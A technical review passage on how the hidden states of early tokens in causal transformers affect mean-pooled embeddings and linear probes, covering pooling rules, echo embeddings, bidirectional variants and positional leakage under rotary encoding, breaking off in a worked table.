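# Early-token hidden states in transformers and how they affect averaged representations and probes

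## Hidden states, causal attention and the ways of averaging them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost every current large language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Researchers use these hidden states to study what a model represents about a text, such as whether the writer sounds angry. They usually have to reduce the many vectors to one, most often by averaging all of them or by keeping only the last. Some who average leave out the opening tokens, reasoning that these tokens' hidden states carry mostly word identity, position and local syntax, and little of the meaning that develops later in the text.

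### One sentence through a decoder

If each word in the sentence "The bank was muddy" is one token, the model looks up a vector for each word in an embedding matrix, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. This token embedding is the same in every context, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Vaswani et al. (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They added to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position, reasoning that a network without recurrence or convolution needs another source of information about word order. Many later models supply position inside the attention step instead.

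The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the hidden state $h_i$ of the token at position $i$:

$$h_i^{\text{mid}} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{(l)}\big(h_i^{\text{mid}}\big)$$

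FFN is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Attn is the attention step, the only step that passes information between tokens. Both steps add their output to the existing hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, which is why hidden states are also called "residual-stream activations". At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The paper also points out that information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. Traces of a word's identity can therefore survive through many layers, and this argument applies throughout a text, not only to its opening.

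Within the attention step, each attention head computes a weighted sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV}$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies across. The limit $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Before turning scores into weights, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and the softmax function that produces the weights turns minus infinity into exactly zero. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a tutorial, works through the mask for a sequence of four tokens, which is the length of the example here.

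| Position | Token | What a decoder can draw on | What a bidirectional encoder can draw on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The | The | The bank was muddy |
| 2 | bank | The bank | The bank was muddy |
| 3 | was | The bank was | The bank was muddy |
| 4 | muddy | The bank was muddy | The bank was muddy |

A decoder is a transformer with the mask, and it generates text from left to right. The mask prevents it from using the word it is supposed to predict. The original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues also had an encoder, in which every position attends to every other. BERT, an older and much-studied model, has only an encoder. Most current language models are decoders, so the third column applies to them.

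Because of the causal mask, "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed" produce identical hidden states for their first three tokens at every layer, so the hidden state at "bank" is the same for both meanings of the word. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) builds test sentences on this principle. The first token can attend only to itself. In many models it is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that is the same for every text, so its hidden state is constant and carries no information about the text. The tokens just after it have a little context, so the first token is not typical of the early ones.

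Whether a token has the right context also depends on which words come before it, not just on how late it appears. In "The muddy bank was wide", the token "bank" comes third but can already attend to "muddy". In a long report that names its subject only in the last paragraph, a token halfway through can attend to hundreds of earlier words but not to the subject's name.

### Early tokens and early layers

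Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, represent the hidden states of a text as a three-dimensional array, $H \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times T \times D}$, for $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and $D$ numbers per vector. Leaving out the third axis gives a grid of layers against positions. The table below shows a few rows of this grid for the example sentence in a 32-layer model. Each cell gives the number of tokens the hidden state can depend on and the number of layers that have acted on it.

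| | 1: The | 2: bank | 3: was | 4: muddy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 30 (late) | 1 token, 30 layers | 2 tokens, 30 layers | 3 tokens, 30 layers | 4 tokens, 30 layers |
| Layer 15 (middle) | 1 token, 15 layers | 2 tokens, 15 layers | 3 tokens, 15 layers | 4 tokens, 15 layers |
| Layer 1 (early) | 1 token, 1 layer | 2 tokens, 1 layer | 3 tokens, 1 layer | 4 tokens, 1 layer |
| Embedding | own token only | own token only | own token only | own token only |

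The hidden states form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, so early tokens are on the left and early layers are near the bottom. States higher in the grid have passed through more layers, and states further right can draw on more of the text.

Research on where models encode syntax and meaning mostly compares layers. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. At each layer, they measured how similar the model's vectors were for paraphrases, and for pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. Paraphrases had dissimilar vectors in the early layers and similar ones in the middle layers. Sentences with matching parts of speech had similar vectors in every layer. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) found that erasing certain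 vectors in BERT's early layers hurt part-of-speech tagging far more than sentiment classification, and that the reverse was true in late layers.

Neither result compares the start of a text with its end. BERT also has no causal mask, so its first tokens have as much context as later ones. Anyone who concludes from such work that the opening tokens of a text are "syntactic" has confused layer depth with token position.

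### Turning many vectors into one

Pooling combines the $T$ vectors in one row of the grid into a single vector. Four pooling rules are common, and they differ only in how much weight they give each token.

| Rule | Formula | Weights on "The bank was muddy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pooling | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Last-token pooling | $h_T$ | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
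| Mean from position $k$ | $\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=k}^{T} h_t$ | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 (for $k=3$) |
| Position-weighted mean | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{1+2+\dots+T}\, h_t$ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

Pooling from position $k$ includes the first two rules as special cases, since $k=1$ gives the ordinary mean and $k=T$ gives the last token. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, set $k$ to 50. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed the position-weighted mean because only the last token of a decoder has attended to the whole text. In a text of 100 tokens, the position-weighted mean gives the first ten tokens about 1 percent of the total weight, compared with 10 percent under the ordinary mean.

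People average hidden states even though the last token can attend to the whole text, because its hidden state can still depend mainly on a small part of it. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites recent work in which last-token vectors depended heavily on the tokens near the end, a problem for long texts. When Springer and colleagues appended one random token to each of their test sentences, last-token pooling did badly, though it had done well on the clean versions.

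Averaging can also change which sentences look similar. Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by its last few hidden states, either concatenated or averaged. Compared with concatenation, averaging made sentences with the same grammatical structure look less alike at every layer and paraphrases look more alike. They attribute this to averaging discarding word order, which grammar depends on and paraphrases tend to change. Averaging may therefore already weaken some of the syntactic and positional signal that people hope to avoid by skipping the opening tokens.

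It is not entirely clear how much the choice of pooling rule matters. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with most passages between 300 and 500 tokens long. It scored each rule by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best rule averaged 0.780 and last-token pooling 0.764. First-token pooling was in the bottom group, which is unsurprising given the causal mask. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat last-token pooling by more, between 0.042 and 0.113.

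Agarwal chose the layer for each model based on how well mean pooling performed there, which could favour mean pooling over the last token, though the rankings hardly changed across the other layers tested. A separate comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found mean pooling ahead of the last token for sentiment by only 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction.

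### Probes, difference-of-means vectors and what they read

Researchers seldom want a pooled vector for its own sake. They want to read a property from it, and the usual tool is a probe, a simple function that takes a hidden state and returns a score. A linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the idea to Alain and Bengio in 2016 and gives the mean-pooled version, which scores every token and averages the scores. Leaving out the constant $b$, linearity gives

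$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top h_t = w^\top \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big).$$

With a fixed linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average of the token vectors, so early tokens affect both equally. This does not hold if one takes the highest token score instead of the mean.

A difference-of-means vector is simpler still. With $\bar{h}(x)$ for the pooled vector of text $x$,

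$$v = \underset{x \in X^+}{\text{mean}}\; \bar{h}(x) \; - \underset{x \in X^-}{\text{mean}}\; \bar{h}(x),$$

where $X^+$ is a set of texts with the property and $X^-$ a set without it. The same $v$ can serve as a probe, by taking its dot product with a new hidden state, or for steering, by adding a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model generates text. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts seven papers that compared ways of finding such directions, and difference-of-means came out strongest in six. Success at one use does not guarantee success at the other: many of the concepts that Agarwal could detect well gave only weak steering.

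A direction can be computed without averaging hidden states over the tokens of a text. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) takes the hidden state at a single token, the positive or negative answer to a prompt, and computes the difference between the mean for positive answers and the mean for negative ones. The resulting direction describes a difference at one kind of position, whereas a direction built from token averages describes a difference between whole texts.

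A researcher must therefore choose token positions twice, once when estimating the direction and again when using it to score something. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* distinguishes these choices and notes that tokens in the middle of a text have their own class means and spread, so a direction estimated from them would differ from one estimated at the last token. The positions can also differ between estimation and use. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from averages over short stories, then applied them one token at a time, for instance at the colon just before a model's reply. In the original stories, the vectors generally responded most strongly to passages where a character's emotion showed, so a direction estimated from an average over a text can pick out particular moments in it.

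Reading a single token is riskier when nobody knows whether the property is available there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and by default the probes read the last token. In five models the probes worked best in the middle to late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe performed near chance in all but the first few layers, so the paper also reports scores averaged over all the prompt's tokens for that model. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* gives "Unclear" as its answer to the general question of which positions to read.

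### The claim about early tokens

The claim examined here is that the hidden states of early tokens distort an average and that those of later tokens hold more of the text's meaning. The first part could be true without the second, because a large constant vector at position 1 could distort an average even if the meaning were spread evenly over the tokens after it.

Researchers have given four accounts of how early tokens affect averaged representations. Springer and colleagues attribute the problem to missing context. An early token cannot encode what comes after it, so including it in the average makes texts with similar openings look more alike than they are. A second explanation is that the average includes signals unrelated to the text's meaning, specifically a component that depends on position and an outlier at the first token. The first token is often an attention sink (a token that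 draws heavy attention whatever its meaning), and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that vectors there are generally more than ten times as long as elsewhere. Wang and colleagues hold that meaning is spread across the tokens a model generates, because the average over all of them matched an independent measure of meaning better than any single token did, including the last. The fourth view is that the choice of token matters most, particularly whether it follows the relevant content, and that choosing a later token helps only by making this more likely.

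## The view that early tokens have read too little of the text

Springer and colleagues start from the fact that an early token can attend to little of the text. Its hidden state stays close to its own embedding and whatever its immediate neighbours add, but an ordinary average weights that state the same as one that draws on the whole text.

### What an early hidden state can contain

The first token in a decoder's input can attend only to itself, so a word in that position has the same hidden state at a given layer in every text. If the model puts a BOS token first, the same holds for the first real word, which can attend only to itself and the unchanging BOS token. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) defines a word's self-similarity at a layer as the average cosine similarity between its hidden states in different contexts. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors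 that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A word that always comes first in a decoder's input therefore has a self-similarity of exactly 1.

Each further position adds one token of context, and the first few additions have the largest effect. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites a finding by Chi and colleagues that the numbers in a token's first-layer vector vary less for later tokens, because their vectors mix more context. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over $k$ unrelated vectors of variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/k$. The variance falls by 50 percent when the context grows from one token to two, but by only 2 percent when it grows from 50 to 51. Variance measures how much mixing has taken place, but not whether the relevant word was included.

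Some of the information that attention adds is very local. Previous-token heads attend mostly to the token immediately before, so in "The bank was muddy" such a head copies information about "was" into the hidden state at "muddy". *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) studies one use of this information, in which the preceding token supplies an address that the model can later use to look up the value that follows it. Attention also joins pieces of words. If a tokenizer splits "muddiest" into "mudd" and "iest", the mask allows only the second piece to combine the two. Both processes happen throughout a text, but a token near the start has little else to attend to. This is the best reason to think that the hidden states of early tokens hold mostly word identity and local syntax.

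Researchers have measured how much of a hidden state still comes from the token itself, though mostly layer by layer. In BERT, *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) put a token's median contribution to its own hidden state at 30.6 percent after the first layer. Through the first three layers, the token itself still contributed more than any other single token. In later layers other tokens often contributed more, but the original token could often still be identified. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) split the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium, a decoder, into a part due to the token and a part due to its context. The two parts pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35. The paper interprets this as a sign that context overwrites the token's identity.

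If context overwrites a token's identity, a token with little context should keep more of it. This inference is reasonable, but neither figure tests it, since both pool all positions and BERT has no causal mask. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) divides a decoder's output at each position into one part per input token, plus a remainder from the network's bias terms. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) alters the earlier part of a text and measures how much the hidden states of later tokens change direction. Either method, applied one position at a time, would show how quickly the token's own share falls.

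*Lost in Context?* (2022) compared word positions in BERT and related models and found that words with the same sense had unusually similar vectors when they came first in a sentence. Differences in part of speech did not explain this. Missing context cannot be the reason, because the first word in BERT can attend to the whole sentence. The paper suggests that the marker BERT puts at the start of every input may be responsible. Unusual hidden states at the start of a text are therefore weak evidence for the missing-context view, and testing that view requires varying the context itself.

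### Sentences that open alike

Springer and colleagues designed such a test, which they illustrate by comparing the sentence "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with two others. "Summer is her favorite but not the temp." means nearly the same, while "She loves summer for the warm evenings" shares only the opening. In a decoder, the hidden states for "She loves summer" are identical in both sentences that begin with those words, so including them makes the two averages more similar.

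Springer and colleagues had GPT-4 write sets of three sentences: a query, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with a different meaning. In one collection the third sentence differed from the query only in its second half, and in the other only in its first half. They averaged the hidden states of Mistral-7B, a decoder, and counted a trial as correct if the paraphrase had higher cosine similarity to the query than the third sentence did. Mean pooling did badly when the difference came in the second half and well when it came in the first. The good performance on first-half differences rules out the explanation that averaged vectors from this model are poor in general.

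Springer and colleagues then looked for the same error in ordinary data. Semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets contain pairs of sentences with human ratings of how close they are in meaning. Using a separate embedding model without a causal mask, they selected the tenth of pairs with the most similar first halves and the tenth with the most similar second halves. Mean pooling overestimated similarity more in the pairs with similar first halves. One such pair was "The best thing you can do is to know your stuff" and "The best thing to do is to overcome the fussiness", which people had rated 0 out of 5. The pattern held in all but two datasets. One of those is small, and the paper has no explanation for the other, STS22.

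In this work, "early" tokens are those in the first half of a short sentence. GPT-4 was instructed to write a first half of under ten words and a second half of at least ten, so the early tokens make up a large part of the sentence. In a text of 500 tokens, the first ten have only 2 percent of the weight in an ordinary mean, so their missing context could distort it much less, unless their vectors are unusually long.

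### Giving later tokens more weight

The simplest remedy keeps the hidden states and changes the average. Muennighoff's position-weighted mean makes each token count in proportion to the number of tokens it can draw on, so $w_i = c\,i$ for some constant $c$. The weights of all $S$ tokens must add up to one, which fixes the constant:

$$c \sum_{j=1}^{S} j = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{S} j} = \frac{2i}{S(S+1)}.$$

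The last token gets $S$ times the weight of the first, and in a long text the first half gets about a quarter of the total weight.

A small example shows the effect. Take two texts of four tokens that open with the same two words and then diverge. Let every hidden state have length one, and let the two tokens in each half have the same vector: $a$ for the shared half, $b$ for the second half of one text and $c$ for the second half of the other. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are at right angles to each other. The ordinary means are $0.5a + 0.5b$ and $0.5a + 0.5c$, so

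$$\cos = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.5.$$

With position weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the shared half gets 0.3 and the other half 0.7. The pooled vectors are $0.3a + 0.7b$ and $0.3a + 0.7c$, and

$$\cos = \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.7^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 0.16.$$

The mask guarantees that the shared vectors are identical. The right angles and the repeated vectors are simplifications.

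The same weights do harm if the texts differ at the start and agree at the end:

| Pooling rule | Similarity when the shared half comes first | Similarity when the shared half comes last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Last token | 0 | 1 |

The right-hand column overstates the harm. In a real decoder, identical words have different hidden states when they follow different openings, so the later vectors would contain some information about the difference between the openings. How much they contain depends on the model, and the formula for the weights does not include this amount.

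Muennighoff compared the rules after fine-tuning decoders to produce sentence embeddings, single vectors meant to capture a text's meaning. In a model with 125 million parameters, the position-weighted mean beat both the ordinary mean and the last token, and its lead over the ordinary mean was larger in a model with 1.3 billion. Others have since used the formula outside search. *WPN* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, used it in training models to stop giving harmful answers. But *Causal2Vec* cites later studies of causal embedding models in which both kinds of mean did worse than the last token. Reweighting is also limited because it reduces the influence of hidden states that lack context but doesn't supply that context.

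### Repeating the text

Echo embeddings, which Springer and colleagues proposed as a remedy, give early tokens the context they lack. The model receives an instruction such as "Rewrite the sentence", followed by the sentence twice. The researcher averages the hidden states from only the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy.

To check that later information reaches early tokens this way, they averaged only over the opening words of the second copy in their three-sentence sets. Those words were the same in all three sentences, so without repetition their hidden states would be identical. With repetition, the paraphrase was typically closer to the query than the misleading sentence was, and that difference could only have come from the words after the opening.

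They also measured the gain on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of datasets for tasks such as search, clustering and similarity rating. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Mistral-7B. The zero-shot columns show the model's scores without fine-tuning, tested on a subset of the benchmark. The other columns show its scores after fine-tuning, tested on all 56 English datasets.

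| Input | Zero-shot, mean | Zero-shot, last token | Fine-tuned, mean | Fine-tuned, last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text once | 45.88 | 32.52 | 62.96 | 63.98 |
| Text repeated | 55.07 | 36.60 | 64.22 | 64.68 |

The paper's headline gains of over 9 percent zero-shot and around 0.7 percent after fine-tuning are differences in points on this scale. The zero-shot gain is about 20 percent of the original score. Probes and difference-of-means vectors usually use hidden states from a model not fine-tuned for embedding, so the zero-shot columns are more relevant to them.

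Most of the gain comes from short texts. Mistral-7B's score rose from 56.97 to 72.40 on sentence similarity, but only from 20.35 to 23.61 on retrieval, where documents are longer. LLaMA-2-7B's scores fell on retrieval (from 18.63 to 16.12) and on sentence-pair classification, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across categories and models.

Repeating a text also lengthens the prompt, which might help for reasons unrelated to context. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by repeating the text but preventing the second copy from attending to the first. The average score on four sentence-similarity tasks dropped from 68.00 to 54.25, while masking a different region of the attention pattern left it at 67.89. This is probably the most direct evidence for the missing-context view, because the tokens and the pooling rule stay the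 same and only access to context changes.

The same paper has some of the worst results for echo embeddings. On four retrieval tasks with documents of up to 8,192 tokens, repetition lowered Gemma2-9B's score on every task compared with an ordinary mean, in one case from 66.69 to 28.52. For Mistral-7B, it helped on two tasks and hurt on two. Document length cannot be the whole reason, because repetition also lowered Gemma2-9B's scores on all four tasks when Ding and colleagues cut the documents to 512 tokens. Length may still play a part, since most tokens in a long document might already have plenty of context, and a second copy might mainly interfere.

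### Why the last token is not enough

The amount of available context can't be the only factor, because the last token can draw on the whole text, yet last-token pooling scores far below mean pooling in the zero-shot setting. Springer and colleagues attribute the low scores to last-token pooling's dependence on the tokens near the end. In their test sentences, a random token disrupted last-token pooling but did little harm to echo embeddings with mean pooling.

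Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseEOL*, found a similar gap in LLaMA-2-7B, which averaged 31.88 on seven sentence-similarity datasets with the last token and 47.06 with the mean. They say the last token does worse because its hidden state serves mainly to predict the next word and because it draws on earlier hidden states that are incomplete. For instance, the token "muddy" can attend only to a hidden state at "bank" that is the same for both meanings of "bank". Springer and colleagues suggest that these incomplete earlier states may also explain why repetition still helps last-token pooling after fine-tuning.

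Lin and colleagues run the model a second time on the text with its words in reverse order, so that each word can attend to the words that originally followed it. They then average the last-token vectors from the two runs. With a prompt that asks for the meaning of the sentence in one word, this raised the score from 74.88 to 78.69. Combining two different prompts on the text in its normal order did not produce a comparable gain, so the benefit does not come only from averaging two vectors. Reversal also raised the score of echo embeddings from 75.17 to 79.05, which suggests that repetition does not recover all the information the mask blocks.

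The effect of the one-word prompt is hard to explain by missing context, though. The prompt raised last-token pooling from 31.88 to 74.88 before any reversal, without giving the words of the text access to what comes after them. In Springer and colleagues' own comparison, a last token prompted for a one-word summary also did well, averaging 54.96 on MTEB against 55.07 for echo embeddings, although the summary prompt was much more sensitive to its exact wording. The model's upcoming prediction at a position seems to matter at least as much as the amount of text before it.

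Ding and colleagues give another reason for the weakness of the last token. They prove an upper limit on how strongly each input token can influence the pooled vector. For last-token pooling, the limit for token $i$ depends on the share of token $i$ that attention and the residual stream carry to the final position. This share can become very small in a deep network. For mean pooling, the limit depends on the average of token $i$'s shares at all positions.

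The averaging has a side effect that bears on early tokens. Consider a single layer that spreads attention evenly over the available tokens, leaving out the residual stream. Each hidden state is then the average of the embeddings so far, and one can calculate how much each word contributes to the pooled vector:

| Pooling rule | The | bank | was | muddy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
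| Mean | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean from position 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Under the ordinary mean, "The" contributes through its own hidden state and every later one. Real attention is far less even, so the numbers are only illustrative. Even so, position weights correct only part of the imbalance, and the first two words still affect the average when their hidden states are left out.

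### Embedding models since echo embeddings

If missing context is the main problem, removing the causal mask should help, and several embedding models do this. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) presents LLM2Vec as an alternative to echo embeddings. LLM2Vec adds a training step to make a decoder work with attention in both directions. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes NV-Embed, which drops the mask during fine-tuning and learns its own pooling layer. In a comparison of models built on Mistral-7B, *Causal2Vec* lists nearly equal MTEB scores for LLM2Vec (64.80) and echo embeddings (64.68).

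Removing the causal mask creates a problem of its own, because the model was trained with it. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B without the mask, it scored 64.23, slightly above the ordinary version's 63.98 but below echo embeddings. *Causal2Vec* reports that removing the mask lowered scores for most of the models it tested, with Mistral-7B the exception. Causal attention also beat bidirectional attention in *Learn Before Represent* (2026), but those models had first been trained to compress text into a few tokens under the causal mask, which gave causal attention an advantage.

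*Causal2Vec* keeps the causal mask and puts a summary in front of the text. A BERT-style encoder with 110 million parameters first processes the text, and its averaged output becomes one extra token near the start of the decoder's input, where every token of the text can attend to it. The final embedding concatenates the hidden states at the summary and end-of-sequence tokens. With Mistral-7B, this reached 66.10 on MTEB, 1.4 points above echo embeddings, without doubling the input. Some of that gain may come from the encoder, which is already a trained embedding model, rather than from better hidden states at the early tokens.

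A single summary can be too little for a long document, so Ding and colleagues divide the text into sentences, copy the hidden state at the end of each one to a block of summary tokens at the front, and average at the end. On the long documents where repetition had hurt Gemma2-9B, this method did slightly better than an ordinary mean on three tasks and clearly better on the fourth. On short sentence-similarity tasks, it scored 53.64, much worse than repetition's 64.46.

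Other developers have kept the causal mask and relied on fine-tuning. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* notes that Qwen3 Embedding keeps causal attention and uses the last token. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), a model for online shopping, does the same with an added end-of-sequence token. Fine-tuning can teach the model to gather the information it needs at the last token, and the pooling rule then matters less. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared pooling rules in Llama-3.2-3B using F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Mean pooling led last-token pooling by 0.864 to 0.853 on a five-class task but trailed it by 0.851 to 0.866 on a fourteen-class task. The paper also tried a learnable token placed before the text, where the mask prevents it from attending to any of the words. It scored barely above chance on the first task and failed on the second.

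## The view that early positions carry a signal about position itself

An early token's hidden state might differ from later ones because of its position as well as its missing context. Hidden states have a positional component, which depends on a token's position and remains after averaging over many texts. If this component is unusual near the start of a text, early tokens could distort an averaged representation even when they have enough context.

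### How position enters a hidden state

Some older models put position directly into the hidden state. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) explains that GPT-2 and GPT-3 learn one vector $p_t$ for each position and add it to the token embedding, so the first layer receives $e_t = E(x_t) + p_t$. The same token therefore starts with different vectors at positions 3 and 300.

Most open models now use rotary encoding (RoPE), which adds nothing to the hidden state and acts only inside attention. To decide how much one token draws on another, an attention head computes a vector called a query from the token that attends and a vector called a key from the token it attends to. The dot product of the two is the attention score. Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R(m)$ for the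 rotation at position $m$, the score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

$$\big(R(m)\,q\big)^\top \big(R(n)\,k\big) = q^\top R(n-m)\,k,$$

which depends on the distance between the tokens but not on where they are. If a pair of numbers turns by 10 degrees per position, a query at position 12 turns by 120 degrees and a key at position 9 by 90, a difference of 30. At positions 112 and 109 the difference is again 30. ALiBi, another method, lowers the score as the distance grows, so it too depends only on distance.

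The causal mask also supplies information about position, because a token's position determines how many tokens it can attend to. Decoders trained without positional encoding still develop hidden states that reveal position. One such signal, mentioned under the missing-context view, is that the numbers in a token's first-layer vector vary less as its context grows.

### Why rotary encoding leaves traces of absolute position

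Rotary models' attention patterns differ by absolute position, although a model whose scores depend only on distance should treat a pair of neighbouring words the same way at positions 50 and 100. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces the difference to two sources.

One is the softmax function, which turns scores into weights by dividing each exponentiated score by the sum over all available tokens. Suppose the score depends only on distance, as rotary encoding intends, and write $g(d)$ for the exponentiated score at distance $d$. Counting positions from 1, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

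$$\frac{g(i-j)}{g(0) + g(1) + \dots + g(i-1)}.$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has $i$ terms, so it depends on absolute position. If $g(d)$ is 1 at distance 0 and halves with each step back, the denominator is 1 for the first token, 1.5 for the second, 1.75 for the third and close to 2 from about the eighth onwards. A token's weight on itself falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0.57 and then settles near 0.5, so nearly all of the change happens in the first few positions.

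The other source is the first token. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B this is a BOS token, and Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that its hidden state was identical across eight prompts. Later tokens attend to this fixed vector, and some attention heads copy information from it into those tokens' hidden states. Qwen-2.5-3B has no BOS token, so the information copied there varies with the first word.

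To measure how much absolute position matters, they fitted two regressions to each head's attention scores. The first had a free parameter for every distance between tokens, and the second added the tokens' absolute positions. They define leakage as the extra share of variance that the second regression explains. They then removed the causal mask, so that the softmax denominator had the same number of terms for every token, and attributed the remaining leakage to the hidden states. The table gives the average leakage by the attending token's position in texts of 256 tokens.

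| Position of the attending token | Llama-3.2-3B, mask / no mask | Mistral-7B, mask / no mask | Qwen-2.5-3B, mask / no mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 0.296 / 0.114 | 0.313 / 0.161 | 0.254 / 0.050 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.080 / 0.090 | 0.070 / 0.078 | 0.065 / 0.015 |
| 13 to 25 | 0.032 / 0.036 | 0.036 / 0.033 | 0.027 / 0.005 |
| 26 to 50 | 0.016 / 0.018 | 0.017 / 0.016 | 0.016 / 0.003 |
| 201 to 256 | 0.003 / 0.001 | 0.003 / 0.001 | 0.003 / 0.001 |

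Leakage falls by about a factor of four after the first five positions and is small beyond the first 25. Part of this concentration may come from the first token rather than from early tokens in general. The first token is in five of the 15 pairs that the first five tokens can form under the mask (counting each token paired with itself), but in only one of the 200 pairs that a token at position 200 can form.

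Ruscio and colleagues tested the first token's role in Llama-3.2-3B by replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random vocabulary item. With the mask removed, the leakage attributed to hidden states in the first five positions dropped from 0.115 to 0.068, or by 40 percent. The drop is about 16 percent of the full leakage with the mask in place (0.288 in this experiment). They do not identify the source of the remaining 60 percent of the hidden-state leakage.

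In a second version of the test, they replaced the first token's hidden state at every layer with an average of the same text's middle tokens, and leakage rose instead, to 0.147. They attribute this to the replacement varying from text to text at a position that is normally constant, which the regression counted as positional. Changing the first token's hidden state can therefore raise or lower the measure, depending on what replaces it, so the 40 percent is at best a rough estimate of how much the BOS token contributes.

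The division into two sources is also uncertain, because Ruscio and colleagues assume that the two parts add up and they removed the mask from models trained with it. They also define leakage on scores before the softmax, which the softmax denominator does not affect. By that definition, removing the mask should make no difference in the first layer, where no earlier attention could have changed the hidden states. Yet it roughly halved the leakage in Mistral's first layer, so they may have measured the weights after the softmax. These problems do not affect the finding that leakage is greatest at the start of a text. But that finding concerns attention and does not directly give the size of the positional component in the hidden states that people average.

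### Separating position from content

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured that component with a method that needs only averages. At a given layer, they take the hidden states $h_{c,t}$ of many texts of equal length, where $c$ is the text and $t$ the position, and write each one as a sum of four vectors:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

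Here $\mu$ is the mean over all texts and positions. The positional component $\text{pos}_t$ is the mean over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context component $\text{ctx}_c$ is the mean over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ is what remains after subtracting the other three terms.

The table works through one coordinate of the hidden state for two texts of three tokens each.

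| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean of the text | $\text{ctx}_c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | +1 |
| Text B | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Mean at the position | 8 | 4 | 3 | $\mu$ = 5 | |
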